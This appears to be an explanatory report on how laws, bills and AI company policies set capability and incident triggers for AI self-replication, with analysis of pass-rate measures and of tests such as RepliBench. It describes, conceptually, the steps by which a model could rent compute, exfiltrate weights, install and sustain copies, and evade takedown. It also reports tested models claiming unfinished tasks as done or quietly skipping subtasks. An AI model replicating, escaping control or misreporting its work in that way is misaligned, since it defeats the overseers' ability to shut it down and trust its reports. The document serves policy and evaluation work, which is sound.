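# Partial Success and Pass-Rate Thresholds in Rules on AI Self-Replication

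## What does it take for an AI system to replicate on its own?

Autonomous replication is the ability of an AI system to set up a working copy of itself on other computers, and to keep that copy running, without human help. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the capabilities that could contribute to a loss of human control over AI. A developer can switch off a system that runs in its own data centre, but if the system has copied itself to rented or hijacked machines elsewhere, someone would have to find and disable every copy. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt by the non-profit testing organisation METR to measure this ability, adds that it becomes much harder to estimate the most such a system could do, because the estimate would have to cover what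 it might manage with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies.

Some laws, bills and company policies require, or could require, a developer to take further precautions once a model can replicate on its own. The condition that brings this duty into force is called the trigger. Deciding whether a model has met the trigger requires a test, which is difficult because replication is a long task and a model may be good at some parts and very bad at others.

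### What there is to copy

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. They determine how strongly the parts of the network affect one another. Anyone who has the weights file and a computer powerful enough to run it has the model.

A language model by itself only turns input into output. Engineers make it into an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps, by wrapping it in software called scaffolding or a harness. Kinniment and colleagues describe the usual loop. The software sends the model a goal and a list of available actions, and the model writes the action to take next. The software carries out that action, for example by running a command on a computer, and adds the result to the model's input for the next step.

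All of this needs considerable computing power, which means specialised chips and the infrastructure around them. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) gave each instance of an open model four Nvidia data-centre chips, each with 80 gigabytes of memory.

For an AI system to count as copied, its weights, harness and prompts must all reach the new machine, according to Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, the requirement depends on the model. If the agent runs on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, it must copy the weights along with its software. A closed model stays on its developer's servers and answers over the internet, so the agent needs to copy only its software and settings. This is far quicker, but the developer can stop the copy by closing the account through which it reaches the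 model.

The notion of self-replication can also cover a script that an AI agent writes and that then copies itself. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) contrasts its own test, in which the AI system itself must end up running on the target machine, with a Google DeepMind task in which an agent writes a self-spreading script that calls a language model as it runs.

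### The sequence

The system first needs somewhere to run. It could rent servers from a cloud provider, though it may have to get past identity checks on new customers. Kinniment and colleagues mention freelance work and cybercrime as possible ways to earn the money. The system could also avoid paying by breaking into other people's machines.

The system then needs the weights, which it can download if they are public. If a company keeps them secret, the system has to get them out of the developer's controlled environment, a step known as exfiltration.

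Next, the system installs the copy by moving a very large file, setting up the software that runs the model, starting it, and attaching the harness and the prompt. Air and colleagues count a copy as working once it answers requests.

The copy must also stay up. Rent falls due, and providers notice odd customers. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) expresses the condition as a race between two rates:

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

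New copies have to start faster than people shut existing ones down. If ten start in a month and twelve are shut down, the population shrinks, however skilfully each copy was installed. Persistence therefore depends partly on the model and partly on how hard cloud companies and the police look for copies, which is difficult to reproduce in a laboratory test.

Finally, the copy has to be able to replicate itself too. Air and colleagues treat this as a stricter criterion than requiring only that the copy responds. The distinction matters because if only the original can make copies, shutting it down ends the growth.

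### The lists do not match

Published accounts divide this sequence differently. *RepliBench*, a set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute, has four domains: obtaining resources, obtaining the model's weights, replicating onto computing power, and persistence, which means keeping access to the machines and staying out of human control for long periods.

METR's 2023 list, in Kinniment and colleagues, covers a system's ability to make money, buy computing power with it, install its own weights and scaffolding, improve itself, and change course when a strategy fails. It has no separate entry for persistence. It expressly excludes the ability to steal the weights, because Kinniment and colleagues wanted a threshold that would still be informative after a leak or theft, when the weights might already be available to the system.

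In 2024 METR proposed a threat model (an account of how harm would come about) called "rogue replication". Air and colleagues summarise it as a distinct class of threat from autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. Their summary emphasises the first and fourth steps of the sequence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) instead lists earning money, acquiring computing power, installing and maintaining copies, and adapting to obstacles. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines replication much more narrowly, as an agent putting a complete, functional replica of itself, with weights, code and runtime environment, onto other machines without supervision.

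| List | Money or computing power | Getting the weights | Installing a copy | Keeping it running | Adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | yes | yes | yes | yes | no separate entry |
| Kinniment and colleagues | yes | theft expressly not required | yes | no separate entry | yes |
| *The AI Risk Spectrum* | yes | no separate entry | yes | yes | yes |
| *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* | no | copying only | yes | no | no |

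Only installation is listed as a separate requirement in every row. This is awkward for lawmakers, because two statutes could both use the word "replication" and cover different models. A model that could do everything except get past its developer's security might meet METR's 2023 definition while failing one of the institute's four domains. A model that copies itself onto machines someone has given it would satisfy only the narrow definition.

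### Ability and inclination

Bengio and colleagues treat capability (whether a system can replicate if it tries) and propensity (whether it does try) as separate conditions for a loss of control. Their third condition is a deployment environment that gives the system the access and the opportunity.

Capability tests are designed to measure what a model can do separately from its propensity to do it. When a model refused a task in Kinniment and colleagues' experiments, the human overseers replaced the refusal with a sentence announcing a plan and let the run continue. Air and colleagues exclude runs in which the model refused from their success rates. Both methods suit a test of capability because refusal is a product of training, and someone who obtains the weights can train it away.

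The triggers at issue here concern a model's capability to copy itself, so a duty can fall on a developer whose model has never shown any tendency to do so. One can fairly object to this, but a capability threshold also covers cases where someone tells the model to copy itself.

Capability is hard to measure because the result depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools and further training. Kinniment and colleagues warn that their results set no upper limit on the risk from a model, because somebody else may build a better harness around it or fine-tune it. A failed test therefore shows only that the model failed with a particular harness and a particular amount of effort.

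### Whole runs, single steps and checkpoints

In an end-to-end test, an agent must complete the whole sequence in one run, from a stated start to a stated finish. A component task tests a single step, with the earlier steps already done. For example, one of METR's 2023 tasks asks an agent to set up a small open model on a rented server. The testers deliberately opened the cloud account beforehand to see how agents handled different steps, so an agent can pass without being able to open an account.

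A milestone is a checkpoint inside an end-to-end run, which the testers record as reached or not reached. Air and colleagues record eight in each run, four for gaining access to the target machine and four for the copying. A milestone and a component task can cover the same step and still give different rates. Suppose 40 of 100 runs get as far as installation and 20 complete it. The milestone rate is 20%, measured over all runs, while the conditional step rate is 50%, measured over only the runs that got as far as installation. A component task would start all 100 runs at installation, from a state the testers had prepared, which is probably tidier than the one an agent leaves behind.

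"End-to-end" also covers only the steps between a test's start and finish. In Air and colleagues' standard runs, the weights are already on the agent's machine at the start, and the run succeeds when the copy answers. Neither the agent nor the copy has to earn money, and the copy does not have to survive for a month.

The AI Security Institute built RepliBench from component tasks, which it derived using a version of fault tree analysis, an engineering method that starts from a failure and works back to whatever must go wrong for it to occur. A model that cannot do the tasks probably cannot replicate, but success at all of them does not guarantee that it can. The first claim depends on each task testing a precursor capability, a skill without which the full capability is impossible. Some commonly listed capabilities may not qualify, such as earning money. A system that takes over machines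 without paying does not need money, so failing to earn it would rule out very little.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes these gaps in terms of content validity, which is how fully a test covers the scope of a capability, and external validity, which is how well its findings carry over to real conditions. Component tasks can cover every skill on a list without testing whether a system can combine them. An end-to-end test includes that step, but its external validity may be poor if it runs on undefended practice machines.

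### Counting successes

Models do not behave identically from one attempt to the next, so testers repeat each task. The pass rate is the share of attempts that succeed, often written pass@1. Two other measures build on it. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass^k, which *τ-bench* (2024) proposed for work such as customer service where consistency matters, is the chance that all k succeed. If the pass rate is p and the attempts are independent of one another, then

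$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

If a model with a 20% pass rate gets ten attempts, the chance that all ten fail is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. Its pass@10, the chance of at least one success, is therefore about 89%. The same model's pass^10, the chance that all ten succeed, is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes pass@k as a measure of the capability ceiling and pass^k as a measure of the reliability floor. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, recommends pass@k where one success is enough and pass^k where users need the same result every time.

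Independence is a strong assumption. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that when attempts share some hidden circumstance, the true pass^k is at least as high as the formula gives, and a large gap is a sign that the repeats were not separate trials. In an extreme case, suppose the model always succeeds on one server set-up in five and never on the rest, and all ten attempts use the same set-up, picked at random. The pass rate is still 20%, but the ten attempts either all succeed or all fail, so pass@10 and pass^10 are also 20% and retrying gains nothing.

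### Two ways to write the clause

A law could impose duties once a model has, in a single run and without human help, obtained computing power, installed a working copy of itself there and kept that copy running for a week. Or it could impose them once a model succeeds in at least half of its attempts at each of three tasks, tested separately: renting a server, earning money, and installing a working copy of itself. Which threshold should a legislature, or a company writing its own policy, prefer?

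The second clause would often be met before the first. A model might manage each task four times in five but fail whenever it had to do them in a row, and then it would meet only the second clause. But a model that cannot earn any money, yet occasionally completes the whole sequence on machines it has taken over, would meet the first clause and not the second.

Another difference is that the second specifies a pass rate, while the first, as worded, requires one success and does not limit the number of runs. This amounts to pass@k with k as large as the testers choose. If attempts are independent, any model with a nonzero chance of success will meet the first condition given enough runs.

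## Where do laws and company policies set the trigger now?

None of the statutes, codes and bills discussed here contains either of those two clauses, and none sets a pass rate for replication or for any step towards it. Instead, they mostly require developers to assess a model's dangers if its training used enough computing power, and to report to the authorities after an incident such as a theft of the weights. Lawmakers have largely let developers decide, in their own safety policies, how capable a model must be before stronger precautions apply. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, used a pass rate for this, but the company has since abandoned that figure.

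### The European Union

The EU's AI Act mentions self-replication in a recital, one of the numbered paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law and explain its purpose. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but they impose no duties by themselves. The text on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page lists "risks from models of making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating'" among the matters that international approaches have identified as needing attention. The same sentence covers chemical weapons, cyberattacks, harmful bias and disinformation. It contains no test or numerical threshold, and it doesn't specify whether the risk begins when a model becomes able to copy itself or only when it does so.

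The Act's heavier duties apply to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a class defined mainly by training computation. The Act presumes that a model belongs to it if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps), whether or not the model can replicate. A model below that figure that can replicate falls outside the presumption, though it might qualify on other grounds. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's Code of Practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would face these duties. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warn that hundreds of models may pass the figure within a few years and suggest that the Commission explore thresholds based on other factors, including capabilities.

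The Code is voluntary, but signing it gives a provider a recognised way to meet the Act's duties, which have applied since August 2025. Every signatory must assess four risks, including "loss of control", which the Code defines as the risk of humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists self-replication as a possible source of this risk. An appendix on sources of systemic risk also includes "capabilities to self-replicate, self-improve, or modify its own implementation environment". The Code therefore treats a model's ability to self-replicate as relevant even if the model has never done so. The glossary does not define self-replication, so a signatory could adopt a narrow definition that covers only installation, or a broader one.

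The Code's closest equivalent to a capability trigger is the "systemic risk tier". For each risk, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier beyond the model's present ability. The signatory also describes in advance which safeguards it would need at each tier. The Code allows other kinds of criteria for some risks, but not for the four on its compulsory list. Loss of control is on that list, so every signatory needs capability tiers for it.

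"Measurable" comes close to requiring a number, but the company chooses what to measure and how low to set its tiers, so it also decides whether partial ability counts. One signatory could set a first tier at success in half of all attempts to rent a server and install a copy, and a second tier at one complete run of the full sequence. Another could set its only replication tier at a month of unaided survival on rented machines. A third might base its loss-of-control tiers on a model's ability to evade monitoring and have no separate tier for replication. Each company would have to justify its choice to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers, but the wording does not rule out any of the three.

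Some other provisions favour an earlier trigger. When a signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must add a safety margin that allows for improvements to the model after the test, weak elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments. A model that scores just under a tier may therefore still be unacceptable. The signatory must also estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far, and it must act if the risk is likely to become unacceptable soon. A company that takes these duties seriously would almost certainly have to prepare before a model achieves a complete replication.

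The Code is more exact about how to test than about what result should count. Testers must elicit the model's capabilities at least as well as relevant misusers could, give it at least the tools that the finished product will have, and guard against sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by a model. The glossary lists "large enough sample sizes" as one sign of a sound evaluation but gives no figure. In its report to the AI Office, the company must explain how it scored each evaluation and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each. Regulators should therefore be able to see the pass rate and the aggregation rule, but only after the company has chosen both.

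One exemption uses test scores more mechanically. A signatory can skip parts of the process for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model whose risks it has already found acceptable. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one, within a negligible margin of error, on every quick benchmark of general and risk-specific capability. The limit therefore depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. A poor result on one benchmark cannot offset a clear advance on another, although the signatory may disregard minor gains that do not materially raise the risk.

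The Code also has a trigger based on events. A signatory must send an initial report within five days of learning, or reasonably suspecting, that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes "(self-)exfiltration of model weights". The report is required even if nobody was hurt. But exfiltration is only one step in self-replication, and a model whose weights were already public could install copies of itself on servers it had paid for without exfiltrating anything. The Code's security duties would not apply in that case either, because they end once a developer makes the weights available for download.

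### California and New York

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes it as mainly a disclosure law. Neither the definitions nor the main duties in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) mention replication. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure, and puts its fullest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

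The definition of catastrophic risk lists three kinds of conduct by a model, one of which is "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". It also requires a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A model that has copied itself to machines beyond its developer's reach has presumably evaded control. Whether the ability to do this amounts to a catastrophic risk depends on what the developer expects the copies to do next. A developer that expects them to mount cyberattacks has reason to set a replication threshold, while one that considers stray copies a nuisance could defend not setting one.

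California law requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they approach "defining and assessing thresholds" for dangerous capabilities. These thresholds may have several tiers, so a company can require some precautions when a model has only partial ability, but it does not have to. The law does not set a pass rate, prescribe a test or specify how demanding a threshold should be.

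The law makes a company's own threshold binding. A large developer has to comply with its framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about doing so. It can still change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could legally raise a replication threshold from 50% to 90% this way, and outsiders could object but not stop the change.

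The law's incident rules would miss some forms of replication. Suppose a frontier model copies its weights to a rented server and runs there for a week before its developer finds the copy and shuts it down, and nobody is hurt. Exfiltration of weights and loss of control each count as a "critical safety incident" only if they result in death or bodily injury. Deception also counts if a model uses it against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer would therefore probably have to report the incident within 15 days if the model had hidden the transfer, but might have nothing to report if the model had used a permission that an engineer carelessly left open and had deceived no one.

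The deception category also excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it. This makes sense for incident reporting, because developers should not hesitate to run tough tests for fear of creating an incident. But a model that deceives its overseers in every such test has not caused an incident, so the incident rules do not make up for a missing capability threshold. The duty to take precautions still depends on the developer's framework.

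New York began with a broader list of events. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) counted as safety incidents both "escape of the model weights" and a frontier model autonomously doing something no user had requested. Either event qualified, even if it injured no one, if it provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damages. The week-long copy in the earlier example would probably have met that condition, and the developer would have had 72 hours to disclose it.

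That first version also covered ability. A developer's safety protocol had to describe tests of whether the model could evade control or help create another frontier model in a way that would increase the risk of critical harm. The developer had to keep records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests, and it could not deploy a model that would create an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. The legislature did not specify which result on a control-evasion test would make the risk unreasonable.

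Hochul complained in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had agreed on changes with the legislature and signed them on 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) repeals the original article and replaces it with one whose definitions are almost identical to California's. An escape of weights now counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The new text also leaves the thresholds to the developer, who must describe "in detail" how it handles them, so it is no more specific than the old one about what a model must be able to do. New York kept its shorter 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

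None of this is binding yet. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424*, part of the New York State Legislature's codified act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Another bill in the legislature would require the state's new AI office, inside the Department of Financial Services, to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks by July 2028. With that power, the office could prescribe a replication test and a pass rate without a further statute.

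### Proposals in Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a June discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, borrows much of California's wording but makes some changes that matter for replication. Like California's law, it includes evading control in its definition of catastrophic risk. But its critical safety incidents include any exfiltration of a frontier model's weights, any loss of control and any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures, even if no one is injured. The draft also has a section on the "federalization" of state laws that regulate AI model development, so a federal trigger might displace those of California and New York.

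In July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It still counts exfiltration and loss of control as incidents without requiring injury. It drops the item on failed mitigation measures and adds two, harm from a catastrophic risk and the kind of deception that California covers. Under either text, the copy that ran for a week would count because its weights had left the developer's storage without authorisation.

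Neither text defines "loss of control". If engineers took an afternoon to find and delete a stray copy, one could say either that they lost control and regained it or that they never lost it. The distinction would matter most for an agent built on public weights, because the exfiltration clause would not apply to it.

On ability, the FRONTIER Act follows the California pattern, in which large developers identify their own risk thresholds and assess their models against them. But the bill would also give outsiders several ways to influence those thresholds. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks within 180 days of enactment. Developers would have to describe how they use a third party to assess the risk that a model will exceed its thresholds. Licensed independent verification organisations would also assess the largest developers.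 To apply for a licence, an organisation would have to submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods it planned to use and a way of keeping them up to date.

Any of these routes could introduce a replication pass rate, but the bill's general standard does not require one. A developer's precautions are adequate if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Under that test, a sufficiently useful model could be acceptable even if it replicated in half of all attempts, and a less useful one could be unacceptable even if it succeeded in only a tenth. The pass rate would be one piece of evidence about the probability of harm. A fixed trigger, by contrast, imposes a duty once the model meets it, whatever the model's benefits.

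The other texts impose duties on companies, but Representative Bob Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, June 2026) would give them an exemption from competition law, which can make it risky for rivals to agree to delay a product. The exemption would apply if the companies coordinated exclusively to reduce certain AI security risks and notified the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission beforehand. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith.

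The amendment uses the phrase "reasonable risk" for self-improvement. It covers AI that autonomously improves its own or other systems' capabilities in a way that creates a reasonable risk of weapons development, disruption of critical infrastructure or reduced human control. It uses "replicate" for outsiders who reconstruct a model's capabilities by querying it. Self-replication would more naturally fall under another item, the potential for an AI system to substantially reduce people's ability to "contain", "disable" or "terminate" it. Because that item requires only potential, two laboratories could probably rely on it well before either had seen a complete replication. A low threshold is easier to defend here than in a mandatory rule, because a company that disagrees with the assessment can ignore the permission.

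Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill on military AI, also from June 2026, has the lowest event threshold of these texts. In the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a "covered incident" includes a model autonomously attempting to exfiltrate its weights or to gain unauthorised access to the systems that hold them. The definition does not require the attempt to succeed and has no exception for tests, so a failed attempt in a laboratory exercise might count. The definition also covers some newly discovered abilities, such as a materially increased capability for cyber offence, if the contractor has not already disclosed them to the Department of Defense. It does not name replication, and the bill would apply only to models that the department buys or uses.

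### Company policies

The laws leave capability thresholds to developers, so the companies' own wording matters. The clearest numerical example is in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which sorted models into safety levels, each with its own safeguards. A model would reach the third level if it showed early signs of autonomous replication, which Anthropic defined as a 50% aggregate success rate on tasks listed in an appendix. Anthropic developed the tests in consultation with METR, then called ARC Evals.

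That rule resembles the second of the two model clauses, but it averaged across the tasks. If a model always passes three of five tasks and never passes the other two, its aggregate success rate is 60%, which would meet Anthropic's trigger but not one that required 50% on each task. Whether averaging is sound depends on how far one step can substitute for another. The phrase "early signs" also shows that Anthropic wanted the rule to take effect before a model had the full ability.

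In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy made autonomy a checkpoint. A model that reached it would undergo further evaluation but would no longer automatically require stronger safeguards. The autonomy thresholds that did require safeguards now concerned a model's ability to do AI research. By then Anthropic had already replaced the listed tasks, which it called placeholders, with others that it considered a stronger assessment. This shows a weakness in the original rule, because 50% is a fixed standard only while the tasks stay the same. Version 3.0, in 2026, dropped replication from the thresholds.

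SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates companies' safety policies, called version 2.0 a step backwards because it replaced quantified thresholds with more qualitative descriptions. The criticism has force because an outsider who sees a model's test results can check whether it passed half of a published list of tasks, but has much less to go on when the company makes the judgement itself. But Anthropic's experience with the placeholder tasks suggests that a number written into a policy can outlast the test it was based on.

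OpenAI and Google DeepMind at first defined their thresholds as complete capabilities, with no pass rate. Under OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework, a model reached the "critical" level of autonomy if it could survive profitably and replicate in the wild with minimal human instruction, escape under the security then in place, or do AI research entirely by itself. OpenAI promised not to develop a model further if it remained at that level after safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 set a critical level at the ability to acquire resources autonomously and use them to run and sustain further copies on rented hardware. The formal threshold was therefore full success, and separate "early warning evaluations" were supposed to alert the company before a model reached it.

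Both companies later moved away from using replication as a trigger. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists it as a research category, so the company studies it but sets no capability threshold that would bring safeguards into force. To qualify for a threshold, a risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing technology, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI judged that replication did not yet meet these criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. METR's 2024 account of rogue replication instead supports treating it as a threat in its own right. The requirement that a risk be measurable is also somewhat circular, because a company has less reason to develop a good measure for a capability that triggers no duty.

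In February 2025 Google DeepMind replaced its autonomy level with levels for "instrumental reasoning". These concern whether a model understands its situation and can evade oversight well enough to undermine human control. The third version of the framework, from September 2025, kept that approach. The company no longer had a threshold for a model's ability to run and sustain copies of itself, although a model good at instrumental reasoning might also be good at replicating.

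Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not replication. Meta reportedly considers a threat scenario achievable only if the model has every capability that the scenario requires. If the same rule were applied to replication, a model that couldn't complete one of the required steps would not meet the trigger. The model that always passes three tasks out of five would have comfortably met Anthropic's 2023 trigger, but it would not meet one based on Meta's rule.

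| Rule | Position | Names replication? | Ability or event? | Does partial ability count? | Replication pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, recital 110 | law | yes | unclear | unclear | none |
| EU Code of Practice | voluntary code | yes | both | if the company's tiers include it | none |
| California SB 53 | in force | no | both | if the company chooses | none |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | effective January 2027 | no | both | if the company chooses | none |
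| Great American AI Act | draft, June 2026 | no | both | not specified | none |
| FRONTIER Act | bill, July 2026 | no | both | if the company or regulator chooses | none |
| Latta amendment | proposal, June 2026 | no | potential is enough | probably | none |
| Gillibrand bill | bill, June 2026 | no | both; attempts count | for some other abilities | none |
| Anthropic, 2023 | replaced | yes | ability | yes | 50% aggregate |
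| Anthropic, 2024 | replaced | as part of autonomy | ability | leads to more evaluation | none |
| Anthropic, 2026 | version 3.0 | not in the thresholds | no replication trigger | no | none |
| OpenAI, 2025 | research category | yes | no replication trigger | no | none |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | replaced | yes | ability | through early warnings | none |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | third version | not in the thresholds | no replication trigger | no | none |
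| Meta, 2025 | other risks only | no | ability | reportedly no | none |

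## What do tests of single steps show?

A regulator or company setting a pass rate for a replication trigger would have to consider existing tests, the broadest of which measure single steps. By late 2025, the best models usually succeeded at obtaining computing power from simulated providers. But even the best of them failed more than half the time at tasks that involved installing copies of an AI system on new machines.

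### The twelve tasks of 2023

Kinniment and colleagues tried the method in 2023. They gave 12 tasks to four agents, three based on versions of GPT-4 and one on Claude. Each agent tried each task once. Nine of the 48 runs succeeded, all on four simple tasks, such as finding a password in a file system or looking up a figure on Wikipedia. No agent set up a small open model on a rented server, although one started a large machine and downloaded some relevant code.

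The researchers chose tasks that they considered easier than real replication, so that an agent capable of replicating would probably pass most or all of them. They tested steps separately because their agents often failed to open accounts with web services. If every task had begun with opening an account, nearly every run would have failed there, and the scores might all have jumped together once a model learned that one skill. They supplied accounts for most of the tasks, which gave them several indicators that could rise at different times and so made the tests more useful for a trigger that is supposed to give some warning.

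### How RepliBench divides the problem

RepliBench, which Sid Black, Asa Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the AI Security Institute (AISI) published in April 2025, is a larger and more systematic version of the same idea. The first four branches of its fault tree are the domains described earlier, and the designers divided each one until they reached skills they could test.

The branches end in 20 task families, which contain 86 tasks in total. AISI's web page for the paper gives 201 families, apparently because a footnote mark has run into the number 20. The institute's blog post gives the number of tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another.

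| Domain | Example family | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | AWS Signup | open a cloud account, including simulated email and text-message checks |
| Obtaining resources | Pass KYC Check | get past a simple identity check with fabricated documents |
| Obtaining weights | Weight Exfiltration | move a set of weights to another server despite security measures of varying strength |
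| Replicating onto computing power | Recursive Replication | install copies across a network and see whether a copy can do the same |
| Persistence | Command & Control | build a system for directing a network of machines, following a fixed specification |

As in a fault tree, some requirements must all be met, while others can be met by any one of several alternatives. AISI treats all four domains as necessary, but a system can satisfy some of them in more than one way, for example by acquiring either money or computing power. A model that fails at one route may succeed at another, so the number of families it passes is only a rough guide to how close it is to replicating.

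The distinction between component tasks and end-to-end tests is also somewhat blurred, because a component task can itself involve several steps. Recursive Replication, for example, requires an agent to start a copy of a model, attach an agent program to it and leave it able to repeat the process. But as Air and colleagues point out, AISI scored the tasks separately and never ran the domains together as one pipeline.

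AISI ran everything in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep an agent from affecting the outside world. Where possible, it simulated outside companies such as cloud providers and payment processors, so an agent that "rented" a server from a simulated provider had not dealt with a real one.

### What the headline result counts

The best model in the April 2025 tests was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to the AI Security Institute, it had a pass@10 above 50% on 15 of the 20 families. When the researchers counted only the hardest variant of each family, the number fell to nine. (The paper's abstract refers to five models and the blog post to seven.)

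AISI's blog post describes the latest models as able to "reliably succeed at many of the core subtasks". The headline figure does not establish this, because pass@10 requires only one success in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, a pass@10 above 50% requires

$$1-(1-p)^{10} > 0.5, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p > 1-0.5^{1/10} \approx 0.067.$$

A model that succeeds at a task about one time in 14 would meet the threshold, as would one that always succeeds. AISI may well have seen reliable performance on many of the tasks, but the count of 15 is not evidence of it. A law that copied this measure would in effect set its threshold at a pass rate of about 7%, which is probably not what a legislator reading "over 50%" would expect.

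### Easy steps and hard steps

Models did best with well-defined interfaces. They could navigate cloud providers' websites, choose a machine of suitable size and handle cryptocurrency payments. They could also write self-spreading programs and extract model weights when the security was simple. They had mixed results in trying to earn money, sometimes persuading simulated people to give them money.

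Every model failed the identity check. Banks and many other financial firms have to verify who their customers are, a process known as "know your customer" or KYC, and the models produced crude documents. AISI inferred that a model would have great difficulty using the traditional financial system without a person's help. But it expected later models to score substantially better, because image generation had advanced since the tests. AI companies were improving image generation for ordinary commercial reasons.

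Models also struggled to get past more realistic defences around the weights, and to set up an agent from scratch on a new machine so that it would keep running. The difficulty with setup probably matters more for a trigger, because a system can sometimes replicate without stealing weights, but it always has to install a working copy.

Some of the failures may have been due to unwillingness rather than inability. AISI saw some models claim to have finished a task without taking any action, and others refuse to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated. Some skipped parts of a task that seemed ethically dubious. Testers can correct for an outright refusal, but unless they read the transcript, a model that quietly skips a subtask looks much like one that couldn't do it. Such behaviour lowers the score, so a trigger based on it could be met later than it should be.

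AISI concluded in April 2025 that the models it had tested posed no credible threat of self-replication, but that the ability could soon emerge if they improved in the remaining areas or had human help. Uuk and colleagues, who reviewed the quality of evidence on loss of control, classified the same results as evidence against autonomous replication. The two readings are compatible because only AISI's includes a forecast. Uuk and colleagues accepted that RepliBench measures the right thing, but advised caution about how fully it covers the capability and how far its results apply outside the laboratory.

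### From 5% to 60%

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reports in its summary that success rates on self-replication evaluations rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. These rates are averages over 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations, so the 60% figure is not a model's chance of replicating. The 11 evaluations together cover all four RepliBench domains. The best model from early 2023 scored below 5%, and by summer 2025 two models had scored above 60%.

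AISI obtained these scores by running each task ten times per model and averaging the share of attempts that succeeded. They are pass rates, so they are not comparable with the pass@10 figures from April. A model that succeeds one time in ten on each task would have a pass@10 of about 65% on each and meet the April threshold in all 20 families, but its average in the December report would be 10%. An average of 60% is therefore much stronger evidence of ability than the earlier headline result, although AISI calculated it on fewer evaluations.

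The average does not show how a model's successes are distributed across tasks. A model can average 60% while always failing some of the tasks, and replication might require one of those.

In the third quarter of 2025, AISI's top scores by domain were 84% for obtaining computing power, 80% for obtaining weights, 70% for persistence and 46% for replicating onto computing power. These scores may come from different models, so they may not describe any single system. AISI describes both persistence and replication as later stages at which models struggle, but the top score for persistence was only 10 points below the one for obtaining weights and 24 points above the one for replication.

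The wording of a trigger would have affected which models met it. If a rule like Anthropic's from 2023, which required a 50% average, had used AISI's 11 evaluations as its tasks, two models would have met the trigger by summer 2025. None of the five leading models in the third quarter would have met a trigger that required 50% in every domain, because none reached 50% for replication.

But 46% is not very far from 50%, and AISI warns against reading much into small differences. It calculates the uncertainty of a score by treating each task as one observation:

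$$\text{standard error} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

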